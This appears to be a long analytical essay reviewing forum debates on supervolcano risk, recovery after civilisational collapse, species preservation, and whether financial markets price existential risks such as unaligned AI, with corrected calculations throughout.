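Wagner doesn't claim to know how many people died, and mentions that genetic methods can't detect a population crash lasting only a few generations. This is more careful than the older theory that the eruption reduced humanity to a few thousand people. *Interventions that May Prevent or Mollify Supervolcanic Eruptions* reports that theory as a common belief. But Wagner also says that almost a million people are alive today for each person who struggled through Toba, which implies 8,000 to 10,000 survivors and is closer to the older theory. That range is close to the "effective population" of 10,000, which Wagner's footnote calls a mathematical abstraction. With the footnote's real population of 50,000, there would be about 160,000 people alive today for each survivor.

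The six-degree estimate looks less secure than it did in 2021. An eruption cools the planet mainly through droplets formed from its sulphur, and large droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out of the air sooner than small ones. Toba left no physical record of the size of its droplets. In McGraw's modelling, published in 2024, the cooling depends heavily on droplet size and peaks at perhaps 1.5 degrees. A Forum post, *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, used that work to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from such eruptions at about 3 in 100 trillion.

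The volcanologist Mike Cassidy objected to relying so heavily on one paper. A climate scientist he consulted was wary of treating 1.5 degrees as the truth, because the models give different results and leave out several processes, including the effects of water and halogens. Cassidy also wanted any estimate to include how people react, since governments that banned food exports could make a bad harvest much worse. This second point bears on Wagner's statement that humanity is now "strong enough to survive a supervolcanic eruption". He is probably right about extinction, and milder cooling makes the claim more likely to be right, but it does not establish that trade and governments, which early humans on the savannah did not have, would hold up.

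### Starting again from a thousand people

In the 2023 thread that Rockwell started, Nathan Young defended his optimism about a world with only 1,000 to 10,000 people left. He cited Luisa Rodriguez for the claim that about 300 people could rebuild the species, and argued that it would be bizarre for every group to fail. Matt Lerner replied that the evidence was thin, and that a species that has lost 99.9999 per cent of its members is normally in serious danger.

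Rodriguez is more pessimistic about such numbers than Young's use of her work suggests. In her post, she judges a collapse very unlikely to cause extinction within about a generation if 90 per cent of people die and a nuclear winter follows, and still fairly unlikely if only 800,000 are left. But she guesses that the odds of extinction pass 50 per cent somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Most of Young's range lies below that. The figure of 300 people is a genetic minimum (she gives a range of 100 to 1,000), and a group with enough genetic variety could still die out for lack of food.

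She takes that difficulty seriously, citing the Franklin expedition, which lost more than a hundred well-equipped men in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. But between one and two billion people now live by subsistence farming, and she expects that after a milder collapse more than 50 million of them would still have the land, tools and skills to feed themselves. She also expects leftover supplies to give everyone else between a year and a decade to learn.

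Her main reason for optimism is that scattered groups fail separately. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is only about 1 in 3,000. For 10,000 survivors in 33 groups of about 300, the same calculation gives 72 per cent. If each of those small groups instead has a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the figure drops to 3 per cent. Young's confidence could therefore be justified, but it depends on an assumption about how small groups would fare, and nobody in the thread had much evidence for one. A nuclear winter would also hit many groups at once, so the true risk is higher than these figures.

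Young then turned to the food in supermarkets, writing that if a city holds enough for a million people for 3 days, it could feed 1,000 people for 30 years. The correct answer is 3,000 days, or about 8 years, but the error doesn't defeat the argument, because the survivors could move on to another city. David Denkenberger, the ALLFED co-founder, had a better objection. In his scenario, the climate is failing and technology has been lost, so people would eat the stored food, and perhaps hunt and fish many wild species to extinction, before the population fell to 1,000. Young's argument assumed a disaster that kills nearly everybody quickly and leaves the shelves full.

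Denkenberger also considered a much longer period than Rodriguez's single generation. He said that the population might take 100,000 years to recover, while supervolcanoes erupt roughly every 30,000 years. If eruptions are independent of one another, the chance of at least one during the recovery is about 96 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the recovery time. Going from 1,000 people to a billion takes about 20 doublings, so his estimate implies about 5,000 years for each. If the population grew by 0.1 per cent a year, recovery would take about 14,000 years and the chance of an eruption would be 37 per cent.

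An eruption also would not necessarily cause human extinction. At one every 30,000 years, there would have been about 17 during the half-million years that Wagner's 50,000 humans survived. Their record is only mildly reassuring, because they were more numerous than Denkenberger's survivors and expert at living off the land, and because we would not exist if they had died out.

Besides volcanic eruptions, he gives other reasons to expect a slow recovery. Farming arose independently in several places, but only once the climate had become mild and stable, and that might not happen again. The Industrial Revolution happened once, and a second one would have to manage with depleted fossil fuels and phosphorus. These obstacles seem to deserve more weight than the eruptions, since they could hold back a population of millions as well as one of thousands.

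### Which values would return

Denkenberger added that a recovered civilization might have worse values than ours, with slavery lasting longer or democracy being less common. The philosopher William MacAskill and Beckstead have both made similar arguments. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, thinks both are too confident.

One of their arguments is that a catastrophe could destroy the democracies in particular. OscarD answers that a nuclear war would also devastate China and Russia, and that the places likely to fare best, such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic. MacAskill also argues that today's level of democracy is a historical accident that probably wouldn't happen again if history were rerun. OscarD partly accepts this, and expects the new world to be democratic, but less so than today's.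 If free institutions help economies grow, the communities that industrialize first and then resettle the rest of the world are more likely to be democracies.

OscarD also had an AI model compile a list of 74 major past civilizations and found about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in Mexico. As OscarD says, this is weak evidence, because judging how democratic an ancient society was and whether it borrowed the idea is guesswork. On values more broadly, ruthless people might do well in the first months by looting, but cooperative communities might do better over the following years.

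Much of this optimism depends on how quickly people rebuild. OscarD expects them to remember democracy and that slavery is wrong if rebuilding takes tens or hundreds of years, but doubts they would after thousands. Those memories would surely be gone after Denkenberger's 100,000 years. Denkenberger's reply to OscarD shows that a quick recovery has its own danger. Even a temporary period of worse values could do permanent harm if a global totalitarian state took hold during it, or if people built a powerful AI then and gave it those values.

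### Saving other species

In a comment on ecological projects, Wagner complains that conservationists plan for a predictable future of gradual damage. Wagner argues that many of their programmes could not survive a recession that cut their funding for a few years, let alone a nuclear war or mirror bacteria. Wagner also lists the danger that advanced AI could make the economy grow so fast that humanity's footprint doubles every few years and takes over the land.

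The first proposal is to freeze tissue, preferably eggs, sperm or embryos, rather than store only DNA sequences. An embryo also carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a sequence on a memory stick leaves these out. Reviving an animal may also require a living relative to carry it, as an elephant might carry a mammoth. The EcoResilience Initiative, a small volunteer group that includes Wagner's wife Tandena, notes that scientists have cloned an animal from a sample stored for 33 years. It also counts some 300,000 species, such as lichens, corals and many parasites, that may be impossible to bring back because they can't live without a particular partner. (The group calls this 0.003 per cent of species, but on the common estimate of about nine million it is closer to 3 per cent.)

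Wagner would protect seed banks against biological threats and add wild plant species, since many banks store only crops. Insects might need a "mostly-automated insect zoo in a bunker", where they would breed for generations until it was safe outside. A commenter on EcoResilience Initiative's *EA for biodiversity* similarly suggested keeping animals in zoos through a nuclear winter if there was enough food, though it would be hard to spare food for animals while people were starving.

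Wagner thinks much of this would be relatively cheap but gives no costs, and admits it is hard to say exactly why a species' survival matters. A large freezing project is now being planned. Human Progress' *US to Create Genomic and Cellular BioVault for Endangered Species* quotes a Reuters report that Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, has agreed with the American wildlife agency to store cells, reproductive tissue and DNA from roughly 2,300 protected species.

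Such a vault suits the fast-growth scenario best. Land would be scarce and money plentiful, so society could let some species disappear and revive them later, or keep others in small, closely managed forests. After a nuclear war the vault would quickly be at risk, because somebody has to keep refilling the liquid nitrogen. Dry seeds stored somewhere cold would probably last longer. Mirror bacteria pose a harder problem because, although the frozen embryos might survive unharmed, the animals grown from them would have to live with the bacteria still in the soil.

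## Why markets may ignore catastrophe, and what altruists should do about it

Somebody has to pay for refuges, seed banks and emergency food years before they are useful. In his October 2021 essay on Peter Thiel, Wagner gives a reason why investors might never fund them, then asks how people in EA should invest the money they plan to give away.

Thiel co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. His essay "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" (Hoover Institution, 2008) is hard to follow, with Bible verses at the head of its sections and a long history of financial bubbles in the middle. An admiring blogger read it twice and asked readers for help with it in *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment* (2008). Wagner calls the essay cryptic and tries to extract its argument.

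### A bet that nobody can collect

Thiel was struck that newspapers reported on nuclear proliferation and engineered viruses in one section and on rising share prices in another. He gives two explanations. People who predict financial doom have been wrong for so long that they have lost most of their money, so they no longer move prices. More importantly, nobody can profit from being right about the end of the world, because there would be nothing left to buy, and anyone who bets on it misses years of gains if the world survives.

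The argument also applies to catastrophes short of extinction. Thiel defines a "secular apocalypse" as a world where capitalism fails, which includes wars and crises that push rich countries into fascism or anarchy. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he ranked a totalitarian world government alongside the technological dangers. Wagner adds good outcomes, such as a sudden takeover by a friendly AI, because these could also wipe out today's investments. His historical example is the ancient Greek city under siege. The attackers promised to cancel all debts and free the slaves if they won. The city's leaders often had to match the promise on debts, so creditors lost their money even if the city held out.

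Wagner points out that the risks investors ignore differ somewhat from those longtermists care about. Even a collapse that humanity later recovered from would ruin investors.

### What the share is worth

Thiel imagines a business that would be worth $100 a share if globalization succeeds, and supposes it has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding. (Wagner finds "globalization" confusing here and substitutes the success of civilization.) If the share is worthless otherwise, its expected value is $10. But it is worth $100 in every world where investors survive, so Thiel asks whether it might make sense to pay any price up to $100. The table repeats the calculation for smaller risks.

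| Chance that civilization fails | Expected value | Value in surviving worlds | Overpricing if buyers ignore the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $98 | $100 | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | $90 | $100 | 11 per cent |
| 90 per cent | $10 | $100 | 900 per cent |

This is why Wagner doubts that the theory is much use as investment advice if the risk is small. Wagner isn't sure that a 2 per cent chance of collapse this century would distort the market much, and suggests that Thiel's approach may make sense only if the chance of collapse within one's lifetime is above about 10 per cent.

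Even these figures favour Thiel's argument, because they assume that the disaster comes before the share has paid anything. A share that pays $5 a year for ever is worth $100 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. A 2 per cent risk spread evenly over a century adds 0.02 percentage points to that rate, which lowers the share's value to about $99.60. Ord's one-in-six risk lowers it to about $96.50, and an ordinary share's price can move that much in a day.

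A risk can be too small for shareholders to notice and still matter enormously to society. Wagner says that even a 2 per cent risk of extinction or collapse this century is "terrifying" and obviously justifies a massive effort, including an EA movement thousands of times larger. Wagner doesn't explain why it should be thousands of times larger, but the general point is easy to defend, because a 2 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Share prices would therefore be a poor guide to how much society should spend on prevention, even if traders priced the risk perfectly.

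Thiel's example also leaves out what the buyer would otherwise do with the money. Suppose the buyer would keep it in cash, and a catastrophe would make cash as worthless as the share. In the failed world the buyer has nothing either way. In the surviving world the share is worth $100, so $100 is a fair price. The economists Andrews and Farboodi give a general version of this argument in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). In their model, the price of a risky asset relative to a safe bond depends only on the worlds that have not yet ended.

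If the buyer would otherwise spend the money on a holiday before the catastrophe, the fair price is $10, because the choice is between $10 of enjoyment now and a one-in-ten chance of $100 later (ignoring ordinary impatience and dislike of risk). Both prices can be right, because the share and a government bond that promises $100 next year would each cost $10 today. Shares would look normal next to bonds, and the risk would show up in the interest rate, which would be 900 per cent. The fair price changes again for someone who could buy tinned food or farmland, which would keep some value in a collapse that people survive.

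### Inferring the danger from prices

Thiel suggests that extreme valuations may indirectly measure how narrow humanity's path to safety is. In his account, people rushed to buy internet shares in 1999 because they no longer believed in a future anywhere else. Wagner finds this interesting but "very subjective and fuzzy". The internet boom is also an awkward example, because ignoring doom can raise a share's price only to what it would be worth if the world survived. The world survived 2000, and people who had bought at the peak still lost heavily.

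Wagner proposes comparing market prices with forecasts. Forecasters try to estimate the real probability of an event, while traders care only about worlds in which they get paid, so the gap between prices and forecasts might measure what Wagner calls "anthropic pressure". Suppose experts think advanced AI is feasible, but markets price AI companies as if they will all go bankrupt. Prices could be this low because an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, could destroy every investor's portfolio along with everything else. Low prices are therefore not necessarily reassuring to people who worry about AI. Wagner thinks investors should treat the price as the chance that AI is possible multiplied by the chance that it will be aligned.

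That formula isn't quite right. Suppose AI is possible with probability 0.8, people will build it if they can, and it would be aligned with probability 0.1. The chance of a world that has AI and survives it is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. But a contract on whether people build AI pays out only in surviving worlds, and these include the 0.2 in which AI was never possible. The total probability of survival is therefore 0.28, so the price should be 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29.

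Wagner's warning still holds, since the price of 0.29 is far below the forecast of 0.8 and would conceal a terrible risk. The error matters more to someone working backwards from the price to the chance of alignment. With these numbers, Wagner's formula would put that chance at 36 per cent when it is really 10 per cent.

The correct formula is very sensitive to the forecast. At the same price, a forecast of 0.7 implies a 17 per cent chance of alignment and a forecast of 0.9 implies 4 per cent. Experts on a new technology can easily disagree by that much. Traders may also think AI is less feasible than the forecasters do, in which case the gap has nothing to do with danger. Wagner expects the comparison to be very messy in practice and hopes better prediction markets will help. Thiel concedes in a footnote to the Hoover Institution essay that nobody can measure his probability directly, because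 the world has only one history.

### People who expect the end should save less

The main objection to Thiel is that fear of extinction should raise interest rates long before extinction happens. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued this on the Forum in January 2023 and later in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People have less reason to save if they may not live to use the savings, and when they save less, there is less money to lend and real interest rates (rates after inflation) go up. In their example, someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of human extinction next year can borrow $10 today at a real rate of zero and expect to repay only $5 on average. The expected repayment stays below $10 until the rate reaches 100 per cent.

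They use a standard formula from economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. Fast growth raises the interest rate too, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save now. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which advanced AI might bring, gives 31 per cent.

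They argue, against Thiel, that "you can short the apocalypse." An investor who foresees it can bet against government bonds, which lose value when rates rise, and take the profit once other investors become frightened. This bet fails if the disaster comes overnight. Borrowing to spend now works either way, and they suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow to pay for AI safety work. Thiel's claim that doomsayers must lose whatever happens is therefore true only of bets that pay out after the apocalypse.

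Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, although Chow and colleagues consider these studies severely limited.

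At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent. Their model gives a rate of 2.8 per cent with no prospect of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) and 5.9 per cent under one well-known forecast of when it will arrive. They concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

We can learn very little from this about risks as small as those Ord and Wagner estimate. The formula adds the yearly chance of extinction more or less directly to the interest rate, so Ord's estimate would add a little under 0.2 percentage points, and a 2 per cent risk over the century would add only 0.02. Both amounts are too small to detect among the other things that move interest rates. Rates would look the same whether markets fully accounted for Ord's estimate or ignored it.

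The method is also bad at distinguishing danger from progress. In the same model, raising the chance that AI is unaligned from zero to 100 per cent lifts the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. And the method works only for extinction risks. People who expect a disaster that would ruin but not kill them have a reason to save more, so economists think such risks lower real rates. Interest rates might therefore be low even if people rightly feared a nuclear war followed by years of hunger, unless they also doubted that governments would repay their debts.

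Some commenters on the post doubted that traders think about these questions at all. One argued that prices can only combine traders' beliefs, and that traders have not assigned a probability to transformative AI. Another replied that traders would then be missing a chance to profit, which should be surprising. A comment that appears to be Wagner's (its writer mentions having analysed Thiel's essay on the Forum) sided with the sceptic, citing how slowly markets seemed to react to Covid-19. The Dow Jones index began to crash on 20 February 2020, more than three weeks after a Forum post had urged people to worry. Defenders of the market answered that investors were waiting for confirmed spread outside China, which came at about the time of the crash.

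Even if markets were slow to react to Covid, their slowness is evidence for a different explanation from the anthropic one. Hardly anyone expected Covid to end the financial system, and some people who bet on a crash made large profits, so traders had good reason to pay attention. The comment blames a failure of imagination, which Thiel also mentions. Wagner likewise writes that most people don't do complicated anthropic reasoning and instead learn from the culture around them to ignore existential risk. This habit seems a more likely reason for neglecting pandemics and nuclear war than any calculation about which worlds pay out.

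### Bond yields and AI news

The economists Andrews and Farboodi have since studied how American government bonds responded to 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields, the returns buyers get from holding the bonds, typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, the average release either made investors expect slower growth or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.2 percentage points. Bliss means such abundance that wealth stops mattering. It affects bond prices in the same way as doom, so researchers can't tell the two apart from bond prices. If doom were the whole explanation, the average release would have removed more risk than Ord estimates for an entire year, so lower expectations of growth seem much more plausible.

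The finding is fragile. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. When these releases are included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a more optimistic explanation for the falling yields. Faster growth would make government debt easier to service, so yields might fall because investors have become slightly more hopeful about AI.

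By August 2026, real borrowing costs in the major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, though it could also be a sign that investors now take transformative AI seriously. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thought investors might be expecting a productivity boom. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models how AI could also raise rates by leading households to compete for wealth before it shifts income from workers to the owners of AI systems.

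Then in October an AI scare pushed yields down. Yardeni (2026) writes in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that the American 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points in a day, to 5.10 per cent, despite inflation reports that would normally have raised it. Investors seem to have feared for growth, whereas fear of extinction should have pushed yields up. Because AI fears could move yields in either direction, it was hard to tell from the bond market in 2026 whether investors were worried about extinction.

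### Investing in the worlds that survive

Thiel's practical advice, which doesn't depend on measuring the risk, is to ask what must happen for the world to avoid a secular apocalypse, and which businesses would do surprisingly well if it did. Investors who assume there is no danger will also underestimate how strange a world that escaped it would be. He thought such a world should contain a "New Defense" industry, which would protect people from destructive technologies instead of inventing new ones.

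Wagner's example is a vaccine technology. Two investors may agree that it would be valuable in a catastrophic pandemic, but one of them underrates the chance of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccine company is worth $20 a share in normal times and $200 in a severe pandemic. The chance of a severe pandemic is 30 per cent, and a third of these would bring down the financial system. Out of 100 possible worlds, a Thielian investor sets aside the 10 that collapse. Of the other 90, 20 have a pandemic and 70 don't, so the share is worth $60 on average. An investor who never thinks about pandemics would pay $20.

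Nearly all the difference comes from taking survivable pandemics seriously, because setting aside the collapsed worlds only raises the chance of one from 20 to 22 per cent. The advice is therefore sound even if you reject the anthropic argument, but it is also less original than it seems.

Investors can also foresee the future correctly without owning a share of it. In his history of bubbles, Thiel describes French speculators who bet on Louisiana through the Mississippi Company and lost badly in 1720. By 2007, he writes, the Louisiana Territory was worth more than all of France, but the speculators had captured almost none of that wealth.

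Thiel also likes insuring against global catastrophes, because an insurer that survives will probably keep a good part of the premiums. Wagner describes this as "perhaps somewhat fraudulently" selling insurance, and notes that it seems at odds with Thiel's praise for assets that can withstand almost any disaster. The owner of a remote bunker does best in the kind of disaster that would hurt an insurer.

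Altruists also have less use for money if everything goes well. Someone who invested for personal gain can enjoy being rich, but a donor who wants to prevent extinction would have little left to spend the money on. After a complete collapse, the money would be useless to both. Wagner tentatively suggests betting instead on near-catastrophes and "warning shots" like Covid-19, after which money is still useful and the dangers are clearly real. Donors might also invest in the technologies and institutions that humanity most needs to get through the dangerous period.

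Wagner allows a possible exception for groups that limit the harm from disasters, such as ALLFED. Such a group could bet on catastrophe, make billions just before a terrible war, and spend them on a last-minute expansion. It would need extraordinary timing to sell its investments, receive the money and start food production before the war closed the markets. The other side of the bet might also never pay. Thiel expects that after something like a surprise nuclear attack, governments would bail out insurers or cancel their policies. A bet that pays off when tension rises, well before any war, seems more practical.

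### Mission hedging and the unfinished portfolio

These suggestions resemble mission hedging, which means holding investments that do well when a donor's cause most needs money. For example, someone worried about a harmful industry might buy shares in it so that they have more money to oppose it if it grows.

Suppose a charity has $100 million, a good and a bad future are equally likely, and a dollar does three times as much good in the bad one. If the charity holds cash, its money does as much good on average as $200 million would in the good future. If it buys a hedge that leaves it with $150 million in the bad future and $50 million in the good one, that figure rises to $250 million, even though the charity still has $100 million on average. Even if the hedge left it with 20 per cent less money in each future, the charity would do as much good on average as it would by holding cash.

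The hedge helps only if a dollar does more good in the bad future than in the good one. If a war or an AI moves too fast for grants to matter, extra money may do less good in the bad future, and the hedge would then make things worse. The investments also have to pay out in that future, which is Thiel's problem again.

Wagner lists mission hedging among several ideas about how altruists should invest and doesn't try to combine them. Some of them conflict. Extra money loses its usefulness more slowly for a charity than for a rich person, which is a reason to take more risk for higher returns, but a mission hedger may have to accept lower returns. Divestment means selling shares that a mission hedger might buy. Supporters of "patient philanthropy" would invest now and give later, whereas the argument of Chow and colleagues implies that donors who expect AI soon should borrow and give now. Choosing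 between these ideas requires a view on how soon the dangers will come and how useful money will be when they do. Wagner considers this an important unsolved problem but "above my pay grade", and a reader replied that it was beyond any one person.

Wagner adds that people can use Thiel's thought experiment to decide where to put their efforts. This avoids the trouble with payouts, because spending ten years developing vaccines can be worthwhile even for someone who never collects any winnings.
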